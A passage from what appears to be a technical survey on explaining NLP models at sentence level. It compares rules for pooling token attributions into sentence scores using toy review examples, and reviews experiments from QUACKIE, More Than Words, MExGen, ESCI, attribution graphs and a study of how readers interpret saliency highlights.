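| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i$ | −0.1 | −1 | +1 |
| Signed maximum | $\max_{i\in S}\phi_i$ | 0.3 | 0 | +1 |
| Largest absolute value, with its sign | $\phi_k$, where $k=\arg\max_{i\in S}\lvert\phi_i\rvert$ | −0.7 | −2 | +1 |
| Sum of absolute values | $\sum_{i\in S}\lvert\phi_i\rvert$ | 1.1 | 2 | 1 |

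By absolute score, "Not good." is more important than "Kind staff." under the sum, equally important under the mean, and less important under the signed maximum.

Only the sum preserves completeness. The sentence scores of $-2$ and $+1$ add up to $-1$, the change in the model's score from an empty text to the full review. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) applies the same property to pairs of texts. It explains why a model finds two inputs similar by scoring pairs of features, and sums these scores over groups such as words without changing the total. The drawback of summing is that positive and negative scores can cancel. If "great" scores $+3$ and "awful" scores $-3$ in the same sentence, the sentence gets 0, the same as a sentence whose words all score 0. Long sentences also add up more token scores, along with their errors.

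The mean has the same sign as the sum and removes the automatic advantage of long sentences, but words that score 0 pull it towards 0. Once "staff" counts as a word with a score of 0, the mean for "Kind staff." falls from $+1$ to $+0.5$, although the model treats the sentence the same way. Walker and Ewetz measure how much one sentence influences another in a model's reasoning by averaging the scores for every pair of tokens, one from each sentence. If a single pair scores 1 and all the others score 0, the mean is 0.17 for sentences of two and three tokens but 0.005 for sentences of ten and twenty.

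The signed maximum measures only evidence in favour of the target. If the target changes from positive to negative sentiment, the token scores become $+2$, $0$ and $-1$, and the score of "Not good." rises from 0 to $+2$. A single extreme token determines the result, and a long sentence is more likely to contain one. The rule is still reasonable for finding the sentence that supports a known answer. In *QUACKIE*, Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020) built a benchmark around that task, using a model that decides whether a passage answers a question. They saw arguments for both the sum and the maximum and tested both.

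By default, Inseq merges neighbouring tokens by keeping the score with the largest absolute value. This finds strong evidence in either direction and preserves its sign, but ignores every other token in the sentence. Small changes in scores can also flip the sign of the result. A sentence with scores of $+3$ and $-3.1$ gets $-3.1$, but if the second score changes to $-2.9$, the sentence gets $+3$.

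The sum of absolute values avoids cancellation by discarding the sign of each score. It measures how much the words matter in total, regardless of direction, and grows with the number of tokens. It also makes noise look important. Twenty irrelevant tokens with random errors of ±0.05 each get a total of 1, the same as "kind". In an ordinary sum, most of those errors would cancel, leaving a total with a typical size of about 0.2.

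Explanations of generated text may also need pooling across output tokens, because each generated token has its own attributions. A sum is easy to interpret if the target scores are log-probabilities, because these add up to the log-probability of the whole generated sentence. Inseq's *aggregation functions* also include a product, because the probability of several tokens in a row is the product of their individual probabilities.

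### Removing a sentence whole

Pooling is unnecessary if the software treats each sentence as a unit from the start. The simplest way to do this is leave-one-out with whole sentences, which gives $-2$ and $+1$ for the toy review, the same as summing the token scores. The two methods agree here because "not" and "good" interact only with each other, and removing their sentence removes the whole interaction.

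Now suppose the model also rewards reviews that contain both "good" and "kind", so that

$$f=2b-4ab+c+2bc.$$

The full review scores $+1$. Shapley values and integrated gradients split the new term evenly, so "not" gets $-2$, "good" $+1$ and "kind" $+2$. The pooled scores are $-1$ for the first sentence and $+2$ for the second. But the review also scores $+1$ without "Not good.", so removal gives that sentence 0. Without "Kind staff." the review scores $-2$, so removal gives that sentence $+3$.

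Both sets of scores are correct. The pooled scores divide the total of $+1$ between the sentences. The removal scores add up to $+3$ because each removal eliminates the term $2bc$, so that term counts twice. The guest's complaint did not lower the review's score, even though the complaint's pooled score is negative, because removing it would also remove the bonus for combining "good" with "kind".

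*The Why Behind the Action* (2026) traces an AI agent's action to sentences in the agent's earlier messages and observations. It scores each sentence by adding two measurements, one taken with only that sentence removed and the other with only that sentence kept.

### Three words that all have to be present

The methods differ more when three words interact. The earlier model, which scores 1 only when "not", "good" and "kind" are all present, computes the product $abc$. Each word's Shapley value is 1/3, so summing gives 2/3 to the first sentence, which has two of the words, and 1/3 to the second. Shapley values computed over sentences give 1/2 to each, because both sentences are equally necessary. Removal gives 1 to each, because the score falls to 0 without either.

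| Model's score | Full review | Summed token scores | Shapley values over sentences | Removing each sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2b-4ab+c$ | −1 | −2 and +1 | −2 and +1 | −2 and +1 |
| $2b-4ab+c+2bc$ | +1 | −1 and +2 | −1 and +2 | 0 and +3 |
| $abc$ | +1 | 2/3 and 1/3 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 and 1 |

These differences all come from how the methods divide interactions among features. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) prove in *Distributing Synergy Functions* that, for a given baseline, any model's score splits in exactly one way into a constant, the effects of single features and pure interactions. A pure interaction is zero whenever one of its features is at the baseline. The Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the features involved.

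Suppose an interaction contributes $\lambda$ to the score and involves the set of words $T$, which are spread over $m$ sentences. A sentence $B$ that contains at least one of these words receives

$$\underbrace{\lambda\,\frac{\lvert T\cap B\rvert}{\lvert T\rvert}}_{\text{summed Shapley values}},\qquad \underbrace{\frac{\lambda}{m}}_{\text{Shapley over sentences}},\qquad \underbrace{\lambda}_{\text{removal}}.$$

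For $abc$, the first sentence contains two of the three words, so summing gives it 2/3, while sentence-level Shapley gives it 1/2. For $2bc$, each sentence contains one of the two words, so both methods give each sentence half. Summed and sentence-level Shapley values can therefore differ only if an interaction is spread unevenly over sentences, which requires at least three words.

### Shapley values for groups

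*groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) defines Shapley values for groups of features by replacing the features in the usual formula with groups. When a text has two sentences, each sentence's value is the average of two changes in the output, one from adding it to an empty text and one from adding it to the other sentence. For "Not good." under $abc$, these changes are 0 and 1.

Grouping also greatly reduces computation. Jullum and colleagues calculate that going from 50 features to 5 groups reduces the number of terms in the formula's sum by a factor of more than $10^{13}$.

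Jullum and colleagues prove that group values equal summed values if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. Independence matters because their method fills in missing features with what the remaining ones predict, so one group can carry information about another. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In a simulation with independent features, the two methods still agreed after products of two features from different groups were added, as the $2bc$ example would suggest. Jullum and colleagues found a large gap, however, after adding terms such as $ab^2$. This is puzzling because these terms also involve only two features, and with independent features the Shapley value splits any two-feature interaction evenly, whatever its form. The gap may come from estimating the values with random samples.

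Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, compare the two approaches for text. Their "indirect" method sums the SHAP or integrated-gradients scores of a sentence's tokens, and their "direct" method runs SHAP on whole sentences. They justify the indirect method by completeness and the common assumption that features are independent. Completeness guarantees the right total but not the right division between sentences, which can be wrong even when the words are independent, as in the product $abc$.

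When a display shows both word and sentence scores, the word scores should add up to the sentence score, and summing ensures this. This is a reason to prefer summed values for text, although Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer them. Summed values do take longer to compute and are not always the Shapley values of the groups.

The Owen value achieves the same consistency in the other direction, by first calculating the Shapley value of each group and then dividing it among the members. *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (2025) gives the formula, which splits each interaction equally among the groups involved and then equally among the participating members of each group. For $abc$, "not" and "good" get 1/4 each and "kind" gets 1/2. The word scores now depend on punctuation. If the guest had written "Not good, kind staff." as one sentence,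 each of the three words would get 1/3.

The SHAP software package calculates Owen values over a hierarchy of features. With a balanced hierarchy, the exact calculation grows only with the square of the number of features. However, the hierarchy joins two groups at a time, so the result can depend on which sentences are joined first. If a model needs three sentences, the two joined first share 1/2 of the credit and the third gets the other 1/2, whereas ordinary Shapley values over sentences give each 1/3.

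Another weakness of summed Shapley values is that they depend on how finely the input is divided. Chen, Chen and Ye (2024) give an example from credit scoring in *Why Groups Matter*. A lender can record late payments as a short-overdue count and a long-overdue count, or as a total and a long-overdue count. Both pairs contain the same information, and the model's predictions are identical. Yet for a borrower with 40 long-overdue payments, the summed Shapley values for payment history come to about 1/2 of the change in score with the first pair and 2/3 with the second. Shapley values computed over groups give 1/2 with both pairs.

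The same can happen with text. Suppose the tokenizer splits "kind" into two pieces and the model needs both. Under $abc$, Shapley values over pieces give each of the four pieces 1/4, so the two sentences tie at 1/2. Shapley values over words would still give the sentences 2/3 and 1/3.

### Moving a sentence as one unit

One might expect integrated gradients to give 1/2 and 1/2 as well if it treated each sentence as a single unit. It doesn't. Let $s_j$ be the fraction of the way that all the embeddings in sentence $j$ have moved from the baseline to their real values, and let $H(s_1,s_2,\dots)$ be the resulting target score. By the chain rule,

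$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial s_j}=\sum_{i\in j}(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i},$$

where $i$ runs over the input numbers in sentence $j$. Integrated gradients moves every $s_j$ from 0 to 1 at the same speed, which is exactly the straight path it already follows for tokens. Integrating both sides, as in the proof of completeness, shows that the sentence's score as a unit always equals the sum of its token scores.

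In the product model, moving "not" and "good" together means setting $a=b=s$. With $c=t$, the score becomes $s^2t$. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that integrated gradients divides such a term in proportion to its exponents, so the sentence with "not" and "good" gets 2/3 and the other gets 1/3. Shapley values over sentences use only the scores at $s=0$ and $s=1$. At those values $s^2$ equals $s$, so the exponent has no effect and each sentence gets 1/2.

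The sentence scores depend on the path from the baseline to the input. If one sentence moves all the way before the other starts, averaging the scores over both orders gives the Shapley values over sentences. If a single sentence moves while the rest of the text stays fixed, its score is its removal score, with the baseline as the replacement. Sequential integrated gradients does the same for individual words.

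Chen and colleagues prove that a group's summed integrated gradients, unlike its summed Shapley values, do not change when an invertible linear transformation recodes the features within the group. In the credit example, payment history gets 0.8 of the change under both codings.

### LIME coefficients

LIME's coefficients need separate treatment because they are not complete. Adding them up still has an exact meaning. For the words in sentence $S$,

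$$\sum_{j\in S}w_j=g(\text{full text})-g(\text{text without }S),$$

where $g$ is the linear surrogate. The sum is the effect that the surrogate predicts for removing the whole sentence. How close this comes to the model's real response depends on the fit, and so on the bandwidth.

For the original toy formula, equal weights give "not" and "good" coefficients of $-2$ and $0$, which add up to $-2$, the true effect of removing the sentence. If each deletion divides a sample's weight by 3, the coefficients become $-3$ and $-1$, which add up to $-4$. As the fit concentrates on single deletions, the sum approaches $-6$, three times the true effect, while the score for "Kind staff." stays at $+1$. A narrow bandwidth therefore improves predictions of the effect of deleting one word but worsens predictions of the effect of deleting a sentence.

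By default, LIME keeps at most ten words, so a sentence whose effect is spread over many weak words may get a score of zero. It also gives one coefficient to all copies of a word. If "good" appears in two sentences, its coefficient estimates the effect of deleting both copies, and there is no correct way to divide it between the sentences. For pooling by sentence, it is better to use the setting that treats each occurrence separately.

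The alternative is to run LIME with sentences as its features. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) does this for prompts of about 15 to 24 sentences. It takes at most 1,000 samples per prompt and fits the formula with the lasso. It weights each sample by $\exp(-d^2/\sigma^2)$ with $\sigma=0.25$, where $d$ is the cosine distance. A prompt with half its sentences removed gets a weight of 0.25, half what LIME's own weighting formula would give it.

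Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020), in *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, leave out the weights. Their method, GUTEK, starts with the versions of the text that have the fewest sentences removed and fits an ordinary linear regression. For a text of five sentences, ten samples can cover every deletion of one sentence and some deletions of two.

Fitting on sentences also changes the units, as it does for Shapley values. For the product $abc$ with equal weights, each word gets a coefficient of 1/4, so the pooled sentence scores are 1/2 and 1/4. A regression on the two sentences gives each a coefficient of 1/2. The pooled scores add up to 3/4, while the sentence coefficients add up to the full change of 1.

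### Which rule answers which question

| Question | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| Would the model's score change if this sentence were missing? | Remove the sentence and run the model again |
| How does the total change in score divide among sentences, counting each word as a contributor? | Sum of Shapley values or integrated gradients |
| How does it divide if each sentence counts as one contributor? | Shapley values over sentences, or Owen values if word scores are needed too |
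| Which sentence contains the strongest word in favour of this label? | Signed maximum |
| Which sentence contains the strongest word in either direction? | Largest absolute value |
| Which sentence has the most effect per word? | Mean |
| Where are the words that matter most in total, whichever way they push? | Sum of absolute values |

Mixing rules in one display can confuse readers. If the model includes the term $2bc$, a display could correctly show a removal score of 0 for "Not good." above word scores of $-2$ and $+1$. A reader who assumes the word scores add up to the sentence score would mistake this for an error.

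## Sentence-level explanations in experiments

The toy reviews show that pooled word scores and direct sentence scores can differ, but only experiments on trained models can show how much this matters in practice.

### Deleting words and deleting sentences

LIME learns from damaged text, and deleting whole sentences should do less damage than deleting scattered words. Rychener and colleagues, who developed the sentence-based method GUTEK, measured the difference. They took 10,000 Wikipedia passages and made two altered copies of each, one missing a random sentence and the other missing the same number of random words. BERT turned every text into a vector, namely the final vector of the marker token that classifiers read. Rychener and colleagues then compared the vectors of the altered and original texts using the Wasserstein distance,

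$$W_1(P,Q)=\min_{\pi\in\Pi(P,Q)}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi}\,\lVert x-y\rVert,$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the two collections of vectors and $\pi$ is a way of matching one with the other. It is the average distance the vectors have to move, under the best matching, to turn one collection into the other. The distance from normal text was 8.6 after deleting words and 4.1 after deleting a sentence.

In another test, they deleted either only five words or, as before, a whole sentence, which averages 27 words in these passages. They then used a random forest to tell altered texts from originals by their vectors. With BERT on Wikipedia text, it was right 81% of the time for missing words and 57% for a missing sentence, compared with 50% for guessing. Results were similar for news articles, product reviews and Reddit posts. RoBERTa was a partial exception, since the forest still detected a missing sentence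 70% to 76% of the time.

A classifier may still judge a text correctly when the text's vector is unusual. To show what could go wrong, Rychener and colleagues imagine a classifier that judges sentiment perfectly, except that it gives the opposite answer when a text has no verb. LIME would delete "was" from "The food was nice." in many of its samples and fit its explanation to the wrong answers.

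Deleting whole sentences also leaves far fewer combinations to explore than deleting words. The passages average 137.7 words in 5.1 sentences, which gives about $2.8\times10^{41}$ ways to delete words but only about 34 ways to delete sentences. Twenty samples cover 58% of those 34.

### A benchmark with a known key sentence

Testing sentence scores requires knowing which sentence the model relied on, but human annotators can only say which sentence *should* matter. Rychener and colleagues built the QUACKIE benchmark around a task whose definition largely determines which sentence matters most. It uses SQuAD 2.0, which pairs questions with Wikipedia passages, some of which contain the answer. The model decides whether the passage answers the question. Deleting the sentence with the answer makes the question unanswerable, so that sentence should matter most for a "yes". The benchmark includes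 only passages that contain the answer and for which the model correctly says "yes".

The ground truth is the whole sentence because the model may not use the answer itself. When asked for the capital of France, a model could recognise from the words "capital of France is" that the passage contains an answer, without relying on "Paris".

Rychener and colleagues checked this reasoning on two models, a RoBERTa classifier trained on the yes/no task and an ALBERT question-answering model. Keeping only the key sentence lowered the average probability of "yes" by 0.03 for RoBERTa and 0.04 for ALBERT, while deleting it lowered the probability by 0.62 and 0.70. The key sentence was therefore nearly always sufficient, but not always necessary. The RoBERTa model's probability always changed by either 0 or 1, so an average drop of 0.62 means it still answered "yes" in about 38% of passages without the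 key sentence. An explanation that ranks another sentence first in such a passage is not necessarily wrong.

The main metric, intersection over union (IoU), divides the number of sentences that are in both the selection and the ground truth by the number that are in either. When a method selects one sentence, IoU is simply the percentage of passages in which it picks the right one. These are the results on SQuAD 2.0:

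| Method | RoBERTa, sum | RoBERTa, maximum | ALBERT, sum | ALBERT, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUTEK, 10 samples (no pooling) | 88.55 | – | 90.53 | – |
| LIME, 10 samples | 37.70 | 34.06 | 38.47 | 35.36 |
| LIME, 100 samples | 58.04 | 57.86 | 69.90 | 68.30 |
| SHAP, 100 samples | 54.85 | 52.45 | 65.92 | 62.34 |
| Gradient | 74.74 | 66.27 | 91.12 | 80.79 |
| Integrated gradients | 66.73 | 62.73 | 85.93 | 87.05 |
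| Random order | 24.64 | – | 25.38 | – |

GUTEK found the key sentence more than twice as often as LIME with the same number of samples, and clearly more often than LIME with ten times as many. But LIME had to estimate more than a hundred word coefficients from only 10 or 100 samples, instead of its default 5,000. Rychener and colleagues expected the default to take close to 200 days on one graphics card. On a random subset of passages, LIME with 1,000 samples still did worse than GUTEK.

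The gradient's results suggest that pooling is not the main problem. When its token scores were summed over each sentence, the gradient method identified ALBERT's key sentence as often as GUTEK did, but RoBERTa's much less often. Token scores can therefore identify the right sentence if the method does not have to estimate them from a few perturbed texts.

Pooling by sum did better than pooling by maximum in 63 of 70 comparisons across seven method settings, two models and five datasets. Five of the seven exceptions came from integrated gradients on ALBERT, where the maximum was slightly better on every dataset.

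A second metric averages the reciprocal of the key sentence's rank, so second place earns half a point. On RoBERTa, GUTEK scored 90.75 on this metric, against 50.29 and 66.50 for LIME with 10 and 100 samples. LIME drew level only on the signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{(s_{\text{key}}-\operatorname{mean}(s_{\text{other}}))^2}{\operatorname{std}(s_{\text{other}})^2},$$

which measures how far the key sentence's score $s_{\text{key}}$ stands apart from the others. With 100 samples, LIME scored 39.30 to GUTEK's 39.48 on RoBERTa, and led by 40.91 to 37.37 on ALBERT. This metric says little about quality, however. Random scores reached 37.70 and 37.34, and the formula squares the difference, so a key sentence far *below* the others also does well. Rychener and colleagues treat the metric as secondary because a method can raise its score by shrinking the variation among unimportant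 sentences. LIME's lasso step does this by setting many coefficients to zero.

QUACKIE suits sentence scores because one sentence usually holds all the evidence, whereas the verdict of a film review is often spread over many sentences.

### Summed and direct scores

In *More Than Words*, Zafar and colleagues tested sentence scores on IMDB film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles, which average 10, 8 and 117 sentences respectively. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each to predict a review's sentiment, a patient's type of disease, or whether an article had a promotional tone. They compared token scores with two kinds of sentence score, one computed directly and the other by summing the scores of a sentence's tokens.

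Zafar and colleagues first repeated their earlier randomization tests, which compare explanations of two trained copies of a classifier, and of a trained and an untrained copy. They count it as better when explanations overlap more between trained copies and less with the untrained copy. With direct SHAP scores, the top quarter of sentences overlapped more between trained copies than the top quarter of tokens did in 8 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The four exceptions all involved the long Wikipedia articles. Sentences overlapped less than tokens with the untrained copy in 10 of the 12 combinations. Summed SHAP scores gave the same two counts. Summed integrated gradients also did better than token scores in most comparisons of trained copies, but overlapped more with the untrained copy in 10 of 12 combinations.

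Part of the difference between sentence-level and token-level results arises because a review has fewer sentences than tokens. For BERT on film reviews, the top sentences for the trained and untrained copies had nothing in common in 49% of reviews, compared with 8% for the top tokens. Zafar and colleagues interpret this as a sign of robustness. But two random picks of two sentences out of ten would have nothing in common 62% of the time, while two random picks of a quarter of the tokens in a 200-word review would almost always overlap.

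The results on variation between runs are easier to interpret. Zafar and colleagues ran SHAP ten times on the same text and model. When they scored sentences directly, the top quarter of sentences was more stable than the top quarter of tokens in all 12 combinations, by 62 to 67 percentage points on film reviews. When they summed token scores instead, sentences were more stable in only 3 of the 12. The advantage therefore comes from giving SHAP fewer features, not from summing its token scores by sentence. A ten-sentence review has only 1,024 possible combinations of sentences, fewer than the roughly 2,000 samples SHAP was allowed, so scoring sentences directly required little estimation.

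Direct scores also did better on a test that removes text in order of score until the label changes. For BERT on film reviews, Zafar and colleagues had to remove 61% of the text using direct SHAP scores and 68% using summed scores. Direct scores required less removal in all 12 combinations, though the test resembles the direct method's own procedure.

### Readers with word or sentence highlights

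Zafar and colleagues then asked workers on Toloka, a paid crowdsourcing site, to label film reviews as positive or negative, or Wikipedia texts as promotional or neutral. Each survey had 50 texts. Workers saw the texts with no highlights, with highlighted words or with highlighted sentences. The highlights were based on explanations of a BERT classifier and covered 10% of the text, whether they marked words or sentences, so the researchers cut off any sentence that went over the limit.

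They collected 2,150 answers on film reviews and 1,950 on Wikipedia, which amounts to 43 and 39 completed surveys. Besides accuracy and time, they calculated the information transfer rate,

$$\mathrm{ITR}=\frac{I(y_h,y)}{t},$$

where $I(y_h,y)$ is the mutual information between a worker's labels and the true ones, and $t$ is the average time per text. Someone who guesses at random has a rate of about zero, however fast they work.

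| Texts | Highlights | Accuracy | Seconds for 50 texts | ITR (bits per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | none | 0.87 | 2,111 | 0.009 |
| Film reviews | words | 0.80 | 2,084 | 0.005 |
| Film reviews | sentences | 0.84 | 2,104 | 0.009 |
| Wikipedia | none | 0.62 | 2,292 | 0.0014 |
| Wikipedia | words | 0.61 | 3,134 | 0.0007 |
| Wikipedia | sentences | 0.65 | 2,047 | 0.0018 |

People did better with sentence highlights than with word highlights on both tasks, but on film reviews they were most accurate with no highlights. Zafar and colleagues suggest that highlights may help only when a task is hard, as the Wikipedia task was.

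The paper concludes that highlighting sentences is significantly better than highlighting words, but its own accuracy tests do not support this. The p-value for the difference was 0.03 on film reviews and 0.10 on Wikipedia, both above the threshold of 0.017 set after correcting for multiple comparisons. The three conditions together differed significantly only on film reviews, where the largest gap was between word highlights and no highlights. The tests also treated all answers as independent, although each worker gave 50, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Times also varied widely, with standard deviations of over 1,100 seconds on Wikipedia, where each condition had 12 to 15 surveys.

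The workers guessed the true label rather than the model's output. Zafar and colleagues argue that the two tasks are almost equivalent because the classifier was right on 92% of film reviews and 94% of Wikipedia articles. This is reasonable for most texts, but the high accuracy leaves few mistakes for testing whether readers can recognise them. A person could also score well by judging the review and ignoring the highlights. The study therefore measures help with labelling and provides little evidence about whether people understood the classifier.

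### From classifiers to generated summaries

A classifier provides a ready-made number to explain, while a generative model may return only a paragraph of text. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, present a framework called MExGen for explaining summaries and answers that a model bases on a supplied document. It needs a function, which they call a scalarizer, that turns the output into a number. If the model's probabilities are available, the function can be the average log-probability of the original output,

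$$S(x)=\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p(y^o_t\mid y^o_{<t},x),$$

where $y^o$ is the original output, $\ell$ its length in tokens and $x$ the altered document.

If only the model's text output is available, MExGen has the model generate a new output from the altered document and measures its similarity to the original output. It can compare embeddings of the two outputs, compute BERTScore, or use another model to estimate how likely the original output is given the new one or whether the original implies the new one. In one example, the question is where Beyoncé was born. After MExGen deletes the sentence that mentions Houston, the model replies that the answer is not in the context, and the similarity falls to 0.01.

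Explanations based on log-probability differ from those based on text alone. For summaries by DistilBART, a small summarization model, rankings based on log-probability had correlations of only 0.43 to 0.58 with text-only rankings, while the text-only rankings had correlations of 0.68 to 0.95 with each other.

MExGen starts with sentences and gives finer detail only where it seems worthwhile. It rescales the sentence scores $\xi_s$ to run from $-1$ to $1$,

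$$\psi_s=2\,\frac{\xi_s-\min\xi}{\max\xi-\min\xi}-1,$$

then splits a sentence into phrases or words if its rescaled score passes a threshold and is among the $k$ highest. The other sentences stay whole, so the number of units remains small.

The scores can come from leave-one-out, a local version of SHAP, or C-LIME, a variant of LIME that uses perhaps five or ten samples per unit instead of thousands in total and removes only a few units at a time. On DistilBART summaries, C-LIME was clearly more faithful than ordinary LIME with the same units and the same number of model calls. This supports GUTEK's choice of samples close to the original text.

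Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested faithfulness by removing the top-scoring units, up to 20% of the tokens, and measuring the area under the curve of the change in output. All three versions of MExGen beat PartitionSHAP, a SHAP variant that scores spans of tokens, in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. On questions answered by Llama-3-8B, for example, C-LIME scored 56.4, leave-one-out 54.9 and PartitionSHAP 38.5, so sampling more elaborate than leave-one-out added little.

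They also asked the models themselves to rank the parts of the document. On one set of news summaries, DeepSeek-V3's rankings scored 10.5 and C-LIME's scored 12.7. On another set, they scored 13.5 and 14.1, respectively. DeepSeek-V3 is an older model and the gap on the second set was small, so it is unclear whether newer models would do better.

In the user study, 88 machine-learning practitioners from a large technology company compared pairs of highlighted news articles with DistilBART's summaries. When asked which method better explained how the model produced the summary, 57% chose explanations based on BERTScore and 35% chose those based on log-probability. They also rated C-LIME as significantly more faithful than local SHAP, although the two had performed almost identically in the removal tests. Participants could not observe what the model had used to produce the summary, so their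 judgements measure plausibility more than faithfulness. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that the study measured perceptions.

### Learning to attribute in advance

MExGen has to query the model again for every document. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) proposes a method called ESCI that makes its queries beforehand. It collects a model's responses to many prompts and trains a network to give each prompt $x$ and response $y$ an "energy" $E(x,y)$, which should be low when they belong together. The training loss for a real pair is

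$$-\log\frac{e^{-E(x,y)/\tau}}{e^{-E(x,y)/\tau}+\sum_{(x',y')}e^{-E(x',y')/\tau}},$$

where the sum covers mismatched pairs and $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in energy count. Many of the mismatches combine part of a prompt with part of the wrong response, which pushes the network to learn links between individual sentences.

A second network then learns to select the prompt sentences that matter for a chosen sentence of the response, $y_T$. If $\tilde{x}$ is the selected part of the prompt and $m$ the vector of selection weights, the network minimises

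$$E(\tilde{x},y_T)-E(x-\tilde{x},y_T)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1.$$

The selected sentences should fit the response, the remaining ones should not, and the last term keeps the selection small.

To test faithfulness, the paper had models write biographies from lists of facts. It measured how well a target sentence survived when the model saw only the selected facts, and subtracted how well it survived without them. A higher result is better. For Llama-3.1-8B, with three measures of survival, the results were:

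| Method | Entailment | Cosine similarity | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| LIME over sentences | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Matching words in the facts and the output | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Llama's own ratings | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

ESCI beat random selection and Llama's own ratings, but LIME over sentences scored better than ESCI on every measure for both Llama and Gemma-2-9B. Gemma's own ratings also beat ESCI on entailment, 0.289 to 0.228. Entailment is the paper's preferred measure because the other two give higher scores to copied wording. Simple word matching did far better than ESCI on those two.

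The main benefit of ESCI is that it needs fewer queries. Training takes 20,000 queries, after which explanations need none, while the paper's version of LIME makes 1,000 queries for each prompt. ESCI therefore uses fewer queries in total after 20 prompts. Against C-LIME, it would take roughly 130 to 270 prompts to break even, because C-LIME, at five to ten samples per sentence, would need only 75 to 150 queries for a typical 15-sentence prompt.

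The networks mostly learn which prompts and responses occur together, rather than how the model reacts when a sentence is missing. An optional training step queries the model with shortened prompts, but in the paper's experiments it was unnecessary on standard benchmarks. ESCI can therefore pick out a sentence because similar sentences usually accompany similar responses, even if this response did not depend on it.

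### Attribution graphs for reasoning

Walker and Ewetz's attribution graphs trace a prompt's influence through a model's intermediate steps. Suppose a user tells a model that Ann has three boxes of four pens and that each pen costs £2. The model writes "There are 12 pens" and then "They cost £24". Scoring the answer directly against the prompt might credit only the price.

For each generated sentence, Walker and Ewetz score all the earlier sentences, set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest to sum to 1. If $A$ is the table of these scores, the total influence along all routes is

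$$Y=A(I-A)^{-1},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Say "There are 12 pens" gets half its score from each of the first two facts, and the answer gets 0.6 from that sentence and 0.4 from the price. Each of the first two facts then receives $0.6\times0.5=0.3$, and the price keeps 0.4.

Walker and Ewetz tested this on arithmetic word problems with irrelevant sentences inserted between the relevant ones. They measured coverage, the fraction of relevant sentences whose score is between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. All three facts about the pens would pass, whereas direct scoring that credited only the price would cover none. Across five attribution methods and four Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, graphs improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. The gains were largest for methods that replace sentences and observe the output. With one of these, coverage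 for Llama 3 8B rose from 0.262 to 0.437. But the best combination reached only 0.635, and the measure assumes that every relevant sentence matters about equally.

They also deleted prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the original output became less probable. Graphs did better in all 120 comparisons on three datasets. Gains averaged 11% to 16%, but some individual differences were tiny.

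The graphs discard negative scores, so they cannot show that a sentence made an output *less* likely. When Walker and Ewetz kept those scores and left out the rescaling, some totals grew enormously, others cancelled out, and faithfulness fell. The method also assumes that influence passes from step to step in fixed proportions. If the scores between sentences were wrong, the method could still produce a neat graph for a model that wrote "There are 12 pens" but worked out the price separately.

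### When words are enough

Rychener and colleagues suggest scoring words rather than sentences in short texts such as tweets, where words depend less on one another. A short text also has few combinations of words to test, and a single score for the sentence "Not good." would hide how "not" reverses the effect of "good".

Word-level explanations can also be better than sentence-level ones when the evidence is scattered. To change BERT's label on film reviews, Zafar and colleagues had to remove 15% of the text when they removed tokens in order of their SHAP scores, but 61% when they removed whole sentences. The important words may be spread over the whole review, and removing the sentences that contain them also removes many words that do not matter.

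Whether to highlight words or whole sentences also depends on what readers need to know. In one review, LIME highlighted "worst", which is quick to read. GUTEK highlighted the full sentence, which made clear that the reviewer meant one of the worst villains and not the plot or the screenplay. Rychener and colleagues suggest even larger units, such as paragraphs, for very long texts whose sentences depend heavily on each other.

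MExGen refines its explanations from sentences to words, which gives readers both levels and limits the number of model calls. Rychener and colleagues point out that this kind of approach solves only the problem of too many combinations. The word scores still come from sentences with words missing, so they carry the same risk of distribution shift as LIME's.

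## How readers interpret highlighted words

Highlights are only useful if readers correctly understand the scores that the colours represent. If "good" is shaded at half strength, readers should see it as moderately important. But they may think a long word is more important than a short one in the same shade, or dismiss a dark red full stop because they cannot imagine why it would matter.

### Rating random colours

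In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from online reviews, with each word on a red background of varying strength. They presented the colours as an explanation of an AI that classified sentiment. The workers rated, from 1 to 7, how important they thought one randomly chosen word in each sentence was to the model.

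The colours were random, not produced by a model, and differed from person to person, so a word's score was unrelated to its length. A real classifier might give long words higher scores, which would make it hard to tell whether people were responding to the length or the score.

No rating is objectively correct for a given shade, so the experiment tests only whether anything besides the colour moves the ratings. Schuff and colleagues fitted a statistical model, called an ordinal generalised additive mixed model, to the 7,500 ratings. In simplified form, it is

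$$y^*=f_1(\text{colour})+f_2(\text{word length})+f_3(\text{word frequency})+\dots+u_{\text{person}}+u_{\text{sentence}}+\varepsilon,$$

where $y^*$ is the importance a person perceives. Six cut points divide this continuous scale into the seven possible ratings. Each $f$ is a smooth curve estimated from the data, $u_{\text{person}}$ absorbs the habits of people who give high or low ratings throughout, $u_{\text{sentence}}$ does the same for sentences, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The full model also includes interactions between pairs of features. Because the software fits all the curves together, $f_2$ compares long and short words that have the same shade, frequency and so on.

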